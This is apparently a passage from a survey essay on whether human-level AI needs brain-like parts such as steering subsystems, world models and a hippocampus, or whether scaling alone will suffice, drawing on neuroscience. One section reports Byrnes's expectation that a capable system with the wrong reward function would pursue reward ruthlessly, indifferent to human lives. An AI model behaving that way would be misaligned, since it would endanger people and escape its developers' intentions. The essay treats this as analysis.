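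Reinforcement learning could also take models beyond imitation. In July 2026, in *LLMs are still mostly powered by imitative learning, not RL*, Byrnes argued that its contribution is small compared with that of imitation. In his invented example, imitation raises the chance of solving a task from about one in 10¹⁰⁰ to one in 1,000, and reward training raises it from there to 90%. Measured in bits, which count doublings of the chance, imitation contributes 322 and reward training about 10:

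log₂(0.9 / 0.001) ≈ 9.8

Yet those last ten bits turn a system that nearly always fails into one that nearly always succeeds, which meets the threshold test for a qualitative difference. Byrnes agrees that reward training matters a great deal in practice. He argues only that it has not given language models a large new body of knowledge like the one AlphaZero built for Go in 72 hours. He writes that mathematicians can follow a language model's recent discoveries using concepts they already have or can learn from human textbooks.

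In a comment on that essay, he repeated that people can figure things out over long periods in a way that language models never will. He said he was stating this opinion without defending it and found it hard to turn into concrete predictions. His 2026 essays give reasons to doubt imitation, but the premise is still mostly a judgement.

### How the two subsystems work together

Byrnes proposes an account of how a brain learns what to want. He divides the brain into a learning subsystem and an innate steering subsystem. The learning subsystem makes up more than 90% of the brain and includes the cortex, hippocampus, cerebellum and amygdala. It begins without useful content and learns during life. In *Intro to brain-like-AGI safety 6. Big picture of motivation*, he presents the account as his current belief, not as a consensus among neuroscientists.

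Marblestone gave the example of a spider in a December 2025 interview with Patel, *Adam Marblestone — AI is missing something fundamental about the brain*. A person has an innate circuit that detects something small and dark moving quickly towards the body. It uses its own simple visual system in the superior colliculus, a part of the brainstem. When the circuit fires, the person flinches and the brain registers a negative reward. The circuit does not represent spiders as such and would not respond to the word "spider".

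A group of neurons, perhaps in the amygdala, meanwhile learns to predict the flinch a moment before it happens. Its inputs come from the cortex, which has developed a concept of a spider. In its simplest form, the learning rule could be:

new weight = old weight + rate × (flinch − prediction)

Suppose that the flinch counts as 1, the learning rate is 0.3 and the link from the spider concept starts at zero. The concept alone then predicts a flinch with strength 0.3 after one fright, 0.51 after two and 0.66 after three. Hearing that there is a spider on one's back activates the same concept, so it now triggers alarm even though no innate circuit has detected a spider. The brain trains similar predictors for other innate responses, such as those to tasting salt or meeting a friend.

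The same predictors help choose plans. The cortex generates a possible thought, such as going down to the cellar, and the predictors estimate which innate responses would follow. The steering subsystem combines these estimates into a value. If the value is high, the thought persists and may lead to action. If it is low, the brain drops the thought and tries another. This is a form of model-based reinforcement learning, in which a system uses its model of the world to predict the results of a plan before acting.

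Patel had heard Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, ask how genes can specify a desire for something as abstract as social status. In Byrnes's scheme, genes only need to specify crude signs of status. The learned predictors then find the neurons in the cortex that anticipate those signs. Marblestone calls the theory very speculative and says it is hard to name the exact next experiment that would test it.

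### Why the motives would change

Byrnes expects a brain-like system to have different motives from a language model as well as greater ability. A language model learns most of its behaviour by imitating text, so it tends to act as people do. Even the Bing chatbot of 2023, which alarmed its users, misbehaved in a recognisably human way. A brain-like system's goals would come from whatever reward function its programmers wrote, and it would not get its behaviour by copying people.

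Byrnes argues that good motives do not appear by themselves. His example is MuZero, a DeepMind program that learns games by reward. If its reward were always zero, it would make random moves forever and never begin to pursue justice. He thinks that human kindness also begins with innate reward circuits, and cites groups of cells in the rodent hypothalamus that direct parenting and aggression. Programmers do not know how to write a reward function that produces kindness. He expects a capable system with the wrong reward function to pursue its reward ruthlessly, indifferent to whether people live or die.

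He thinks language models already show a mild version of this. As developers add more reinforcement learning, it dilutes the decency the models acquired from imitation, though he does not know how quickly.

The MuZero example shows that a system of this type needs some reward before it can have goals, but not that reward makes a system ruthless. Byrnes himself says that people learn from reward and that most of them care about others, which he attributes to innate social drives that nobody has yet reproduced. His pessimism about the motives of such systems therefore depends on how hard those drives are to copy, which is why he has made the design of reward functions a research priority.

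### Marblestone's many loss functions

Marblestone takes up Byrnes's theory. Byrnes calls the cortex the secret of human intelligence, but Marblestone suspects the secret lies largely in the brain's loss functions, the measures of error that a learning system is trained to reduce. A language model in pretraining has one simple loss function, its error in predicting the next token. Evolution may have given the brain many, which apply to different areas and switch on at different stages of development. He compares them to a large body of code that gives each area its own curriculum. The essay in Asterisk traces this idea to 2016, when progress in deep learning suggested that specialised loss functions might teach an animal exactly what its way of life required.

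If this is right, a person may learn from less data because evolution has already determined what the brain learns and when. A sudden change would also be less likely than Byrnes expects, because researchers might have to discover the loss functions one by one, and each might bring only a modest gain. But they could try each new function on existing networks without first understanding the cortex.

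Marblestone told Patel about another possible difference, which he calls omnidirectional inference. An area of cortex might be able to predict any part of its input from any other part, not only what comes next. It would learn to estimate p(A | B) for any two sets of variables A and B. It could predict a sound from a sight, a sight from a sound, or an upcoming laugh from a conversation.

Patel asked why developers could not get the same result by training a network to predict every token from every other. Marblestone answered that this might be the way, but he said a network trained to fill one gap might fail at another it was not trained on, whereas a more powerful method could choose which gap to fill as needed. He also said that nobody knows whether the cortex learns by something like the standard training method for neural networks. Omnidirectional inference is still a hypothesis about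 the brain and has not yet produced a measured gain in AI.

### LeCun's world models

LeCun set out a complete design in 2022, in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*. A perception module estimates the current state of the world, and a world model predicts how each possible action would change it. The cost module rates the predicted states. Part of that module is fixed by the designers, and LeCun compares it to the amygdala. The other part, called the critic, learns to predict future costs. The actor looks for the sequence of actions with the lowest total cost:

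choose a₁, …, aₙ to minimise C(s₁) + … + C(sₙ), where sₜ = f(sₜ₋₁, aₜ)

Here f is the world model, s is a state, a is an action, and C is the cost. A short-term memory, which LeCun compares to the hippocampus, records states and costs. A configurator adjusts the other modules to suit the task. The fixed cost and the critic closely resemble Byrnes's innate circuits and learned predictors, although LeCun arrived at them through engineering.

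The world model learns from video and other observations. A network called an encoder turns each observation into a representation, a list of numbers that summarises it. A predictor then uses the representation of one part of a video to predict the representation of another. Training reduces the distance between the prediction and the actual representation:

error = distance(predictor(encoder(x)), encoder(y))

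A system that had to predict every pixel would have to model unimportant details, such as how each leaf moves in the wind. An encoder can leave these out. But it could also reduce the prediction error to zero by giving every observation the same representation, so designers add training rules to prevent this collapse.

Assran, Bardes and colleagues, including LeCun, tested part of the design at Meta in *V-JEPA 2* (2025). They trained a model on more than a million hours of internet video, and it scored 77.3% on a test of recognising movements. They then trained a predictor on less than 62 hours of video from robot arms to learn the effects of the arms' actions. The researchers tested the system on robot arms in two laboratories that were absent from the training data, giving it pictures of the goal. It planned the arms' movements, and they picked up and placed a cup in 80% of attempts and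 a box in 65%. Octo, a model trained to imitate robot demonstrations, succeeded in 15% and 10% of attempts.

These results support LeCun's claim that predicting representations is a good way to learn about the physical world. However, the tasks were short, and for picking and placing the researchers supplied pictures of the intermediate steps. The system scored predicted outcomes only by their distance from the goal picture. The researchers did not test a configurator, a learned critic or projects lasting days, so the experiment gives little evidence about the general abilities Byrnes has in mind.

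### What would become of the language model

Byrnes expects language models to help researchers find the new method, as programming libraries and search engines do, but he would not keep one in the finished system. LeCun's design has no language model at its centre either, but one could be attached. The V-JEPA 2 researchers connected their video encoder to a language model to answer questions about videos. Marblestone's proposals fit most easily with existing models, because developers could train a similar network with more loss functions or with gaps in more places.

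The essay *Steering subsystems* suggests that developers may find it irresistible to add a steering subsystem to a language model, and that doing so may bring rapid gains in ability. Byrnes would expect much smaller gains, because the underlying network would still lack the cortex's way of learning. A large success would be strong evidence against his view. A failure would not show that he is right, because people who think some other part is missing would also have predicted it.

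## The view that scaling supplies the missing functions or absorbs them gradually

Some people doubt that AI needs brain-like components or a new way of learning, because they expect larger models and more training to produce the same functions. Others think developers will have to add something but expect progress to stay smooth when they do. People often believe both that no component is missing and that progress will be smooth, but neither belief implies the other. Karpathy thinks components are missing and still expects slow, steady progress. The pseudonymous essayist Gwern thinks no special component is missing, but he has proposed a training change that he believes would make models qualitatively different.

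### The bitter lesson and its author

The best-known argument for relying on training is *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) by Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning. Sutton found the same pattern in several fields over 70 years of AI research. Researchers built their own knowledge into a system, which helped at first, but a general method that used far more computing power later overtook it. The chess program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode how people understand chess. The same happened in Go 20 years later. In a speech recognition contest in the 1970s, statistical methods beat systems that contained knowledge of words and the human vocal tract.

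Sutton concludes that "building in how we think we think does not work in the long run", and a developer who adds one module per brain region might be repeating that mistake. But Sutton mainly objects to building in knowledge about the world, such as ways to think about space or objects. He recommends building in general methods that can discover such knowledge, and a memory that quickly records whatever happens to the system is arguably one of them. In his computer vision example, modern networks dropped hand-designed features but kept one built-in structure, convolution, which applies the same small filter across a whole image. The engineers who developed it drew on studies of the visual cortex. This history is stronger evidence against a module that contains a theory of human planning than against a memory store or a reward signal.

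Sutton now criticises language models, although people often cite his essay as a reason to build larger ones. In *Richard Sutton*, a September 2025 interview with Patel, he said that they learn to predict what a person would say rather than what will happen. He also said that they have no goal in conversation, so they get no signal about whether they said the right thing. He granted that they use massive computation, but said they use it to absorb human knowledge, which is limited by what the internet contains. He expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them, which would be another instance of the bitter lesson.

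Patel asked why developers could not start from a language model and then let it learn from experience. Sutton answered that this isn't bad in principle but has always turned out badly in practice. He speculated that researchers get locked into the approach they started with. Yet according to The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Richard Sutton says pure generative AI can't do real science*, he counts Claude Code, a programming agent built on a language model, among the systems capable of true discovery, because it can test what it produces. A language model can evidently be a good starting point where such tests exist.

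Sutton has left John Carmack's company Keen to build an alternative, an AI that learns in real time on about 20 watts, roughly the power of a human brain, according to Constantin (2026), in *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab*. In Sequoia Capital's podcast episode *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he said that language models amount to about a quarter of intelligence and called catastrophic forgetting "totally curable". In his design, OaK, an agent would set its own subproblems and learn a skill for solving each one. He admits that he cannot build it yet, according to 胡 (2026), in *图灵奖得主理查德·萨顿*. On whether language models are enough, his view is closer to that of Byrnes and LeCun than to that of the people who cite his essay.

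### Gwern's case against "architecture magic"

Gwern discusses the brain more directly in *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, which he wrote mostly in 2024. He gives several reasons to doubt what he calls "architecture magic", the idea that biological neurons form a near-perfect architecture whose advantage engineers don't yet understand.

The most obvious candidate for a missing component is the brain's learning rule. Artificial networks learn by backpropagation, which works backwards from the error at the output to calculate how each weight should change. Real neurons probably cannot do exactly this, because a connection seems able to use only nearby information. Donald Hebb proposed the first such local rule in 1949, and researchers have proposed many since. Gwern reports that, at best, these rules perform about as well as backpropagation. He quotes Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural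 networks, who suggested that GPT-4 may have a much better learning algorithm than people do.

Gwern's next reason is that convolutional networks and transformers have very different designs, but their errors fall at similar rates as developers scale them up. In the scaling law E = aC⁻ᵇ, they have similar values of b, the number that matters for the slope test. The transformer was also still a relevant baseline seven years after its invention. If today's designs were badly flawed, Gwern would expect their curves to break often or level off far below human performance. A commenter on Byrnes's 2025 essay made a similar point about newer designs such as Mamba and RWKV, which match the transformer without substantially beating it.

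Neuroscience has also contributed little to the leading models. Researchers now map the entire wiring of brains, but Gwern sees no effect of this work on the best networks, and he thinks even attention was only very loosely inspired by the brain. He regards the human brain as a scaled-up primate brain, with no major invention for engineers to copy.

The slopes may be similar because all good designs are approaching the same limit, or because they share a limitation. Transformers, Mamba and RWKV all learn by backpropagation and are usually trained to predict the next token, so comparing them tests only a change of architecture. Byrnes proposes a different learning algorithm, and Marblestone proposes different loss functions. Neither proposal implies that rearranging a network's layers would change b.

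The poor record of local learning rules is more relevant to Byrnes's view. It shows that researchers' guesses about the brain's rule have performed badly, but he already says that nobody has guessed right. His view is equally consistent with neuroscience having contributed little. Gwern's evidence is stronger against anyone who expects a large gain from giving an ordinary network a more brain-like layout.

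Gwern also describes how scale might substitute for a missing part. Developers who want a model to cope with new material can make it larger, lengthen its context, or adjust its weights on each new input as it runs, which researchers call dynamic evaluation. He reports that these methods are partly interchangeable. With dynamic evaluation, a small model can perform as well as a much larger one, or as one with far more relevant text in its context. A company that never solved continual learning could then get some of the same benefit by making its models larger. Gwern also claims that catastrophic forgetting does not happen in large pretrained models, because they have so many weights to spare, while Sutton treats it as a problem that needs a new training method. Gwern does not give a general rule for how much extra size matches a given amount of learning, so it is unclear how much of the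 benefit a company could get this way.

### The anomalies Gwern concedes

Gwern does not think that scaling explains everything. People learn from several orders of magnitude less data than language models do, and he finds none of the usual explanations satisfactory. Most of the enormous stream of information from the senses is redundant, and deaf or blind people often have normal fluid intelligence. Children can choose what to learn about, but they often watch the same video hundreds of times. He also doubts that having a body explains the difference, because training on robot data has not improved other abilities, whereas language models have greatly improved robots. This is some evidence against the weight that Rao and colleagues give to action, although developers have had far less robot data than text.

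Gwern lists other puzzles too. Changes to an image that a person would hardly notice can make a network misclassify it, and more than ten years of work has not fixed this. Language models can memorise a page after training on it once, which almost nobody can do by reading it once. GPT-3 has about 0.1 trillion weights, while a very loose estimate for the brain is 100 trillion connections, each of which may be equivalent to thousands of GPT-3's weights. On that count, GPT-3 should have less than 1/100,000 of a brain's knowledge. Gwern finds 1/1,000 more plausible, but that would mean that brains use their connections very inefficiently.

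Gwern suggests that one difference in training explains all these puzzles. A language model has few weights relative to its training data, so it settles on memorised facts and statistical shortcuts that work most of the time. A brain has vastly more connections and much less data. If it also changes drastically as it learns, it may escape the shortcuts and find a more general solution, which he calls "catapulting".

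His model for it is grokking, which researchers found in small networks trained on arithmetic. The network first memorizes the training problems and gets nearly every new problem wrong. After much more training, it sometimes starts to solve new problems too, because it has learned a real algorithm.

To test the idea on language, Gwern would train a network with more than 10 trillion weights, and possibly more than 100 trillion, on about 100 million carefully chosen words. The learning rate, which sets how far each step changes the weights, would repeatedly rise and fall. One pass through that text with 100 trillion weights would take about 8 × 10²² operations, by the usual estimate of six operations per weight per token. The computing power that trained GPT-4 would be enough for roughly 250 passes, although holding so many weights in memory would be a separate difficulty. Gwern proposes trying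 small models first, on the hardest 0.1% of arithmetic problems, and looking for a change in b, because a better average score would not be enough.

He calls the proposal speculative and says there is essentially no research on language models of this size. If he is right, ordinary components and a different training schedule would supply the missing functions, but the improvement could still be abrupt. The model would look worse than its rivals until it began to generalise on many tasks at once.

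Two findings would count against the claim that training alone supplies the functions. One is an ablation in which an added component raises *b* on fresh tasks. The other is a function that nothing inside the models performs, and on which they score near zero even as they grow, until developers build a component for it. A component that only lowers *a* would be compatible with the claim, because more computing power could produce the same gain.

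### Whether weak versions would come first

One commenter on Byrnes's essay agrees that a new method is coming but expects it to arrive gradually, because researchers seldom find the most efficient form of a method first. The earliest version that matched top human experts might need 1,000 times as much computation as a brain uses in a lifetime, and companies with large data centres could run it long before it fitted on Byrnes's gaming card. The commenter expects that more than a year before then, somebody will have used a large cluster to automate big parts of AI research. Developers could also combine early versions with language models, so the gains would add to the existing trend.

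The commenter thinks a brain-like method could also learn from human text. People have read very little compared with a language model. A modified version of the brain's algorithm might do better if it used 10²⁶ operations to imitate the best data, and it would then become useful earlier, while still less intelligent overall.

Byrnes answered with a thought experiment in which Alice has a module that makes her repeat whatever she has heard Bob say in the same situation. He expects this reflex to hinder her understanding, though being able to predict what Bob would say would help her. The commenter replied that imitation gives language models more than reflexes, since training on miscellaneous code improves them in many other contexts. A developer could also avoid Alice's problem by keeping the new system separate from the language model and having it consult the model as a person would.

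Byrnes has a better defence, based on where he starts counting. His 0 to 30 person-years begin only once the new method does something that language models cannot, so he excludes work on weaker versions. Better language models therefore make the transition look shorter, because the new method has to improve more before the count begins. This answers the objection to his estimate, but it does not show that the remaining improvement is easy.

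The commenter used Go to estimate that climb. In one training run, DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero went from about the level of the thousandth-best human player to somewhat above the best between hours 15 and 40. From this and other evidence, the commenter estimated that ten times more computing power moved such programs up by 2 to 4 standard deviations of human skill. Getting from a skilled player to a strongly superhuman one, a distance of 5.5 standard deviations, would then take roughly 30 to 300 times more. For AI in general, the commenter expects only about 1.2 standard deviations per factor of ten near the top of the human range. At that rate, the same climb would require an increase of

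10^(5.5 / 1.2) ≈ 38,000 times

Whether that would be slow depends on how much computing power the method needs at first. If it first works on one gaming card, in line with Byrnes's guess, scaling it up 38,000 times would take the computing power of 38,000 such cards, which the largest companies could supply. If it first works only in a large data centre, those companies would have to wait years for the hardware or find a more efficient algorithm. The two sides disagree about sharpness partly because they disagree about how much computing power the first working version will need.

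Another commenter argued that evolution can keep a change only if it is useful at once, so the brain's algorithm should consist of many separately useful innovations, although one of them might provide most of the value. A third replied that engineers developed the steam engine in small steps from cruder machines, but someone who copies a finished engine piece by piece may have nothing that runs until the last piece is in place. Researchers who copy a brain likewise need not follow the order in which evolution built it, so gradual evolution does not guarantee gradual discovery.

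### How long the wait might be

In May 2026, Scott Alexander argued in *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, an essay on Astral Codex Ten, that needing a new paradigm would not put AGI far in the future. The essay addresses people who dismiss the risks of AI because they think language models are a dead end. Alexander estimates the wait for the missing discovery with Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something which has lasted a certain time will probably last about as long again. If the discovery is as large as the transformer, the last comparable one came in 2017, nine years earlier, so he gets a median wait of nine years and a 25% chance that it comes within three. If it is as large as modern deep learning, the last came in about 2010, and he gets a median wait of sixteen years and a 25% chance that it comes within five.

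These figures follow from the assumption that today is equally likely to fall anywhere in the gap between the last such discovery and the next. Let T be the time since the last one and u the fraction of the gap that has passed, so that the whole gap is T/u. The remaining wait is longer than t if T/u is greater than T + t, which means that u is less than T/(T + t). Since every value of u from 0 to 1 is equally likely,

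P(wait > t) = T / (T + t)

The median wait is the time t at which the probability that the discovery has not yet arrived falls to 1/2, which gives t = T, the paradigm's current age. That probability falls to 3/4 at t = T/3, so there is a 25% chance that the discovery arrives by then. A nine-year-old paradigm therefore has a 25% chance of a successor within three years, and a sixteen-year-old paradigm has the same chance within 5.3 years.

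| Last comparable discovery | Years since, in 2026 | 25% chance within | Median wait | 75% chance within |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning before answering (2024) | 2 | 8 months | 2 years | 6 years |
| Transformer (2017) | 9 | 3 years | 9 years | 27 years |
| Modern deep learning (2010) | 16 | 5 years | 16 years | 48 years |
| Multi-layer network (1967) | 59 | 20 years | 59 years | 177 years |

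All the dates come from Astral Codex Ten, but Alexander uses only the middle two. The conclusion depends mostly on which row is the right comparison. Byrnes wants a new learning algorithm, and it is hard to say whether that would be more like the 2010 advance or the 1967 one.

Past dates are a poor test of the rule. Modern deep learning came 43 years after the multi-layer network. Someone who applied the rule in 1976 would have expected to wait about 9 more years and waited 34, while someone who applied it in 2000 would have expected 33 and waited 10. The median is too short during the first half of any gap and too long during the second, so the rule would do equally well on any list of dates. Its usefulness now depends on whether today is a typical moment. Alexander thinks it isn't, because the number of researchers has grown so quickly, and he treats his figures as an upper bound.

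The exact formula matters less than the choice of comparison. If discoveries as large as the transformer came at random, once every nine years on average, the chance of one within three years would be 1 − e^(−3/9), or 28%. A more serious problem is that the next large discovery may not supply what language models lack. If only half of them would, the 25% chance falls to about 12%.

A commenter on Byrnes's essay gave a reason to expect a discovery soon that doesn't rely on waiting times. A training run with as much computation as a human brain performs in a lifetime, perhaps 3 × 10²³ operations, cost about $200,000 and might cost $30,000 five years later, so many more people could experiment at that scale. Still, the commenter thought such reasons alone justified no more than about 25% within ten years. Sutton is more optimistic, giving human-level AI a 25% chance within five years and 50%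 within fifteen in IBM's *AIに学習を教えた男によれば、人間レベルの知能は思っているよりも近い*. Alexander's rule gives the same odds if T is 15, although Sutton was estimating when human-level AI would arrive, not when a paradigm would.

Alexander also argues in Astral Codex Ten that switching to a new paradigm would interrupt progress only briefly. He expects AI companies to ignore new paradigms while scaling works. If it stops working, he expects them to spend a few months trying existing proposals, after which progress will resume where language models stopped, at the same rate. ChatGPT appeared five years after the transformer, but he attributes most of that delay to scaling up, which companies have now done.

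This is plausible for a method that can use the same chips and data. But Gwern says very large clusters would be much less useful for catapulting, because it needs many training steps one after another. Alexander's reasoning is also stronger on where a new method would start than on how fast it would improve. Companies would switch only to a method at least as good as the one they had, so ability should not fall, but the new method could then improve much faster, as Byrnes expects.

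The claim of smooth progress would be wrong if a method that had contributed nothing to the leading systems overtook them within a year or two and kept improving faster than the earlier trend. It would also be wrong if adding one part to an existing model produced several years' worth of gains at once. It would be evidence against Byrnes's view if early versions of a brain-like method earned money for years inside ordinary AI systems, doing things that language models alone could not.

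## What brain evolution and brain injury show about adding parts

Gwern describes the human brain as a scaled-up primate brain, repeating a conclusion of the neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel, who developed a way to count the cells in a whole brain. If people surpassed other apes just by having more of the same tissue, scale has already produced new abilities without new parts. But engineers have more reason to ask what particular regions do if those regions changed out of proportion to the rest. Brain injuries add a different kind of evidence because they remove a part from a brain that otherwise works.

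### Counting neurons

Neuroscientists used to say that the human brain has 100 billion neurons, although nobody could cite a source for the number. They usually counted cells in thin slices and extrapolated, which works poorly because the density of neurons varies widely between regions. Darwinian Conservatism's *86 Billion Neurons in the Human Brain Explain Our Human Nature* (2026) describes Herculano-Houzel's alternative. She cuts a brain into its main parts and dissolves each one in a detergent that destroys the cell membranes but spares the nuclei. The nuclei spread evenly through the liquid, so she can estimate the total from a small sample. An antibody that binds only to the nuclei of neurons lets her distinguish them from the nuclei of other cells.

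Herculano-Houzel (2009), in *The Human Brain in Numbers*, reports that brains grow by different rules in different groups of mammals:

brain mass ∝ (number of neurons)ᵏ

Brain mass grows in proportion to the number of neurons raised to a power of about 1.55 in rodents and 1.06 in primates. A rodent brain with ten times as many neurons is 35 times heavier, while a primate brain is only 11 times heavier. This is why a capuchin monkey has 3.7 billion neurons in a 52-gram brain, while a capybara, a giant rodent, has 1.6 billion in a 75-gram brain.

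She fitted the primate rule without human data and then compared its predictions with the human counts.

| Neurons, in billions | Predicted for a 1.5 kg rodent brain | Predicted for a 1.5 kg primate brain | Counted in people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole brain | 12 | 93 | 86 |
| Cortex | 2 | 25 | 16 |
| Cerebellum | 10 | 61 | 69 |

The total is within 8% of the prediction, so she calls the human brain a linearly scaled-up primate brain. The parts fit less well, with 36% fewer neurons in the cortex than the rule predicts and 13% more in the cerebellum. Still, the cortex holds 19% of all neurons in the human brain, a share similar to that in several other primates and rodents. Gabi, Neves and colleagues (2016), in *No relative expansion of the number of prefrontal neurons*, found that the prefrontal region, at the front of the cortex, holds about 8% of cortical neurons in both people and other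 primates. Some researchers still maintain that prefrontal areas expanded disproportionately.

The human neuron counts come from few brains. Goriely (2025), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, objected that the figure of 86 billion is an average from the brains of four men. A later count of five women aged 71 to 84 averaged 67 billion, and the nine brains together ranged from 62 to 95 billion. Lent (2025), in *Yes, the human brain has around 86 billion neurons*, defended the original figure. The dispute matters little for comparisons with apes, because even the lowest human count is nearly twice the 33 billion neurons that Herculano-Houzel estimates for a gorilla in *In the Light of Evolution* (2013). Her estimate for a chimpanzee is 28 billion.

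She argues that people may owe their abilities simply to this large number of neurons. Because neurons work in combination, she expects ability to rise faster than the number of neurons, and perhaps to cross thresholds. A larger brain alone could then produce what looks like a jump in ability. But her claim about ability is a conjecture, because she counted only cells.

The total number of neurons cannot be the whole explanation, because it also matters where they are. *The elephant brain in numbers* (Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues, 2014) reports that an African elephant had 257 billion neurons, three times the human average. But 97.5% of them were in its cerebellum, which left about 6 billion in the rest of the brain, compared with 17 billion in people.

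### Regions that changed out of proportion

Herculano-Houzel had also reported that the human brain is only 10% larger than expected for a primate of human body size. Miller, Barton and Nunn (2019), in *Quantitative uniqueness of human brain evolution revealed through phylogenetic comparative analysis*, criticise the method behind such results because it treats related species as independent and because including humans when fitting the curve pulls the curve towards them. Using methods that account for the species' family tree, they found that the relation between brain size and body size shifted when human ancestors diverged from other primates, and again with modern humans and Neanderthals. Skull capacity rose from 458 millilitres in *Australopithecus afarensis* to 969 in *Homo erectus* and 1,478 in modern humans.

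This criticism concerns brain size relative to body size, so it does not affect the neuron counts. Miller and colleagues also agree that the human neocortex (nearly all of the human cortex) is not exceptionally large relative to other brain structures. They found that the cerebellum had grown disproportionately in apes.

*Rapid Evolution of the Cerebellum in Humans and Other Great Apes* (Barton and Venditti, 2014) had reached a similar result. It suggests that a larger cerebellum helped apes learn complex sequences of actions, which later supported human technology and perhaps language. But *Phylogenetic comparative analysis of the cerebello-cerebral system in 34 species* found no statistical evidence that apes have relatively large cerebella, and attributes the conflict partly to small samples and small differences. The cerebellum may also have changed internally. *Asymmetric scaling of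 cerebellar cortex and deep nuclei reshapes input-output architecture* reports that the rear areas of the cerebellum grew far more than the front areas or the deep nuclei that carry its output. This evidence is suggestive at best, because the the study compares only marmosets, macaques and humans.

Karpathy suspects that engineers could do without a cerebellum, but these findings are a reason to hesitate before leaving one out. They are weaker support for adding new parts, because all jawed vertebrates have some kind of cerebellum, and apes enlarged and rearranged the one their ancestors already had.

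New brain structures are more prominent over longer periods of evolution. Bennett (2021), in *Five Breakthroughs*, divides the history of the human brain into five steps and ties each to physical changes and the behaviour they allowed. In his account, the first brains let worm-like animals steer towards food and away from danger. Early vertebrates learned from reward with the help of the basal ganglia. Early mammals had a neocortex and could simulate actions before taking them, and primates used new frontal areas to model other minds. Language came last, with humans. In a companion paper, *What Behavioral Abilities Emerged at Key Milestones in Human Brain Evolution?* (2021), he offers 13 hypotheses about when abilities such as episodic memory and map-based navigation appeared.

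If Bennett is right, animals repeatedly gained new kinds of ability when the structure of their brains changed, which is close to what people who want to add missing parts to AI systems expect. But each of his steps combines many changes, so the history doesn't show what any one change contributed. Researchers also have to infer the behaviour of extinct animals mostly from their living relatives.

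Bennett's account is compatible with Herculano-Houzel's because they mostly describe different periods. The basal ganglia and neocortex appeared long before apes, and the enlargement she measures came much later. *Evolutionary Pathways in Brain Morphology, Development, and Behavior in the Primate Lineage* describes a comparison of 201 species of reptiles, birds and mammals in which major shifts in the rate at which neuron numbers evolved were very rare and very old. Scale may explain most of the later changes, but they happened in brains that already had their main parts.

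### The short interval between apes and humans

The ancestors of people and chimpanzees separated roughly six or seven million years ago, a short time for a complicated organ to evolve. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten argues from this that slow, deliberate reasoning probably emerged when evolution scaled up the chimpanzee brain. People have no new lobe for such reasoning, and the prefrontal area most associated with it consists of ordinary-looking neurons.

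Sam's genetic explanation is that a new type of brain region needs many mutations, while enlarging an existing one may need only a change that lets its precursor cells divide one more time, which doubles their number. Going from a chimpanzee's estimated 28 billion neurons to a human's 86 billion takes log₂(86/28) ≈ 1.6 doublings. *The case for DUF1220 domain dosage as a primary contributor* hypothesizes that extra copies of a single segment of protein-coding DNA drove much of the expansion.

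People also use the short interval to argue that a small change is enough. Byrnes takes it as evidence that the core of intelligence is simple, so one discovery could bring most of the gain. The commenter on Astral Codex Ten uses it both to argue that scaling produced deliberate reasoning and to guess that AGI may be fewer than ten additions away, each comparable to training models to reason before they answer.

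The interval can support both arguments because enlargement and small changes happened together. It is good evidence against the idea that human intelligence needed dozens of complicated new organs after the split from chimpanzees. But it cannot show whether a chimpanzee brain with three times the neurons and no other change would have produced human intelligence. *Human brain evolution writ large and small* (2012) makes the same point about the anatomy, where by-products of a larger brain are hard to separate from specific adaptations for language or for understanding other minds.

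The threefold increase in brain size from apes to humans is small compared with the increases between language models. GPT-3 had roughly 100 times as many weights as GPT-2, and it performed much better without becoming a different kind of system in every respect. The comparison is loose because neurons and weights are not equivalent units, but it suggests that either the ape brain was already near a threshold or something besides its size changed.

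The timing of human achievements further weakens the argument. Herculano-Houzel estimates from skull sizes that Neanderthals and *Homo heidelbergensis* had 76 to 90 billion neurons, within the modern human range. Farming began only about 12,000 years ago, long after brains had reached their present size. Much of the difference between a chimpanzee and a modern engineer therefore accumulated through culture. Language models learn from the written record of that culture, which no enlarged ape brain had to start with.

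The comparison also starts from a complete brain, since a chimpanzee already has a hippocampus, basal ganglia, an amygdala and a cerebellum. Enlarging that brain shows what scale can do when those parts are present, but it gives little evidence about whether a language model needs them. Sam accepts that human association cortex is mostly enlarged older tissue, but thinks language models lack what the rest of the brain supplies.

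### Removing a part and adding one

Injury can show that a person needs a brain part for some ability. It is weaker evidence of what the same part would do for a system that never had it, because the rest of the injured brain usually still works well. In the earlier toy model, damage that cuts a person's memory from 90% to 2% reduces success on the task from 73% to 1.6%. Suppose an AI system's language works 90% of the time, its planning 10% and its memory 2%. Raising its memory to 90% increases its success from 0.2% to only 8%. Success changes by a factor of 45 in both cases, but the AI system still fails at most attempts.

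### Losing the hippocampus

In 1953 the surgeon William Scoville treated Henry Molaison's severe epilepsy by removing tissue from the inner part of both temporal lobes, including much of the hippocampus. The operation relieved the seizures, but Molaison, known as H.M., could no longer form lasting memories of new facts and events. According to *From Phineas Gage and Monsieur Leborgne to H.M.*, he could hold information in mind for about 30 seconds.

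*A Case of Post-Traumatic Retrograde and Anterograde Loss of Autobiographical Memory* reports that the patient did not recognise the hospital staff or remember that his favourite uncle had died three years earlier. He kept his personality and general knowledge. He could still learn motor skills, and he eventually learned the layout of his house by walking from room to room every day. *Compensating for Language Deficits in Amnesia I* gives his IQ as 116 at age 44 and 112 in his early seventies, but also describes language deficits.

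Herd's comparison of a language model to an amnesiac fits H.M. well in one respect, because he too had plenty of knowledge and could reason about what was in front of him. His case supports the claim that episodic memory can be lost while other abilities remain, and that losing it severely limits a person in most jobs. But H.M. still learned slowly through practice, which a released language model normally does not do. An artificial hippocampus would let the model store events quickly, but the model would still lack the gradual learning that H.M. retained.

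He had also lived with a hippocampus for 27 years before the operation, so the rest of his brain had developed alongside it and had long practice using what it stored. A language model given a memory store after training would still have to learn what to save and when to look for it, which is where Herd found agents weak. Restoring H.M.'s hippocampus would have been a much easier test than giving one to a system that had never used it.

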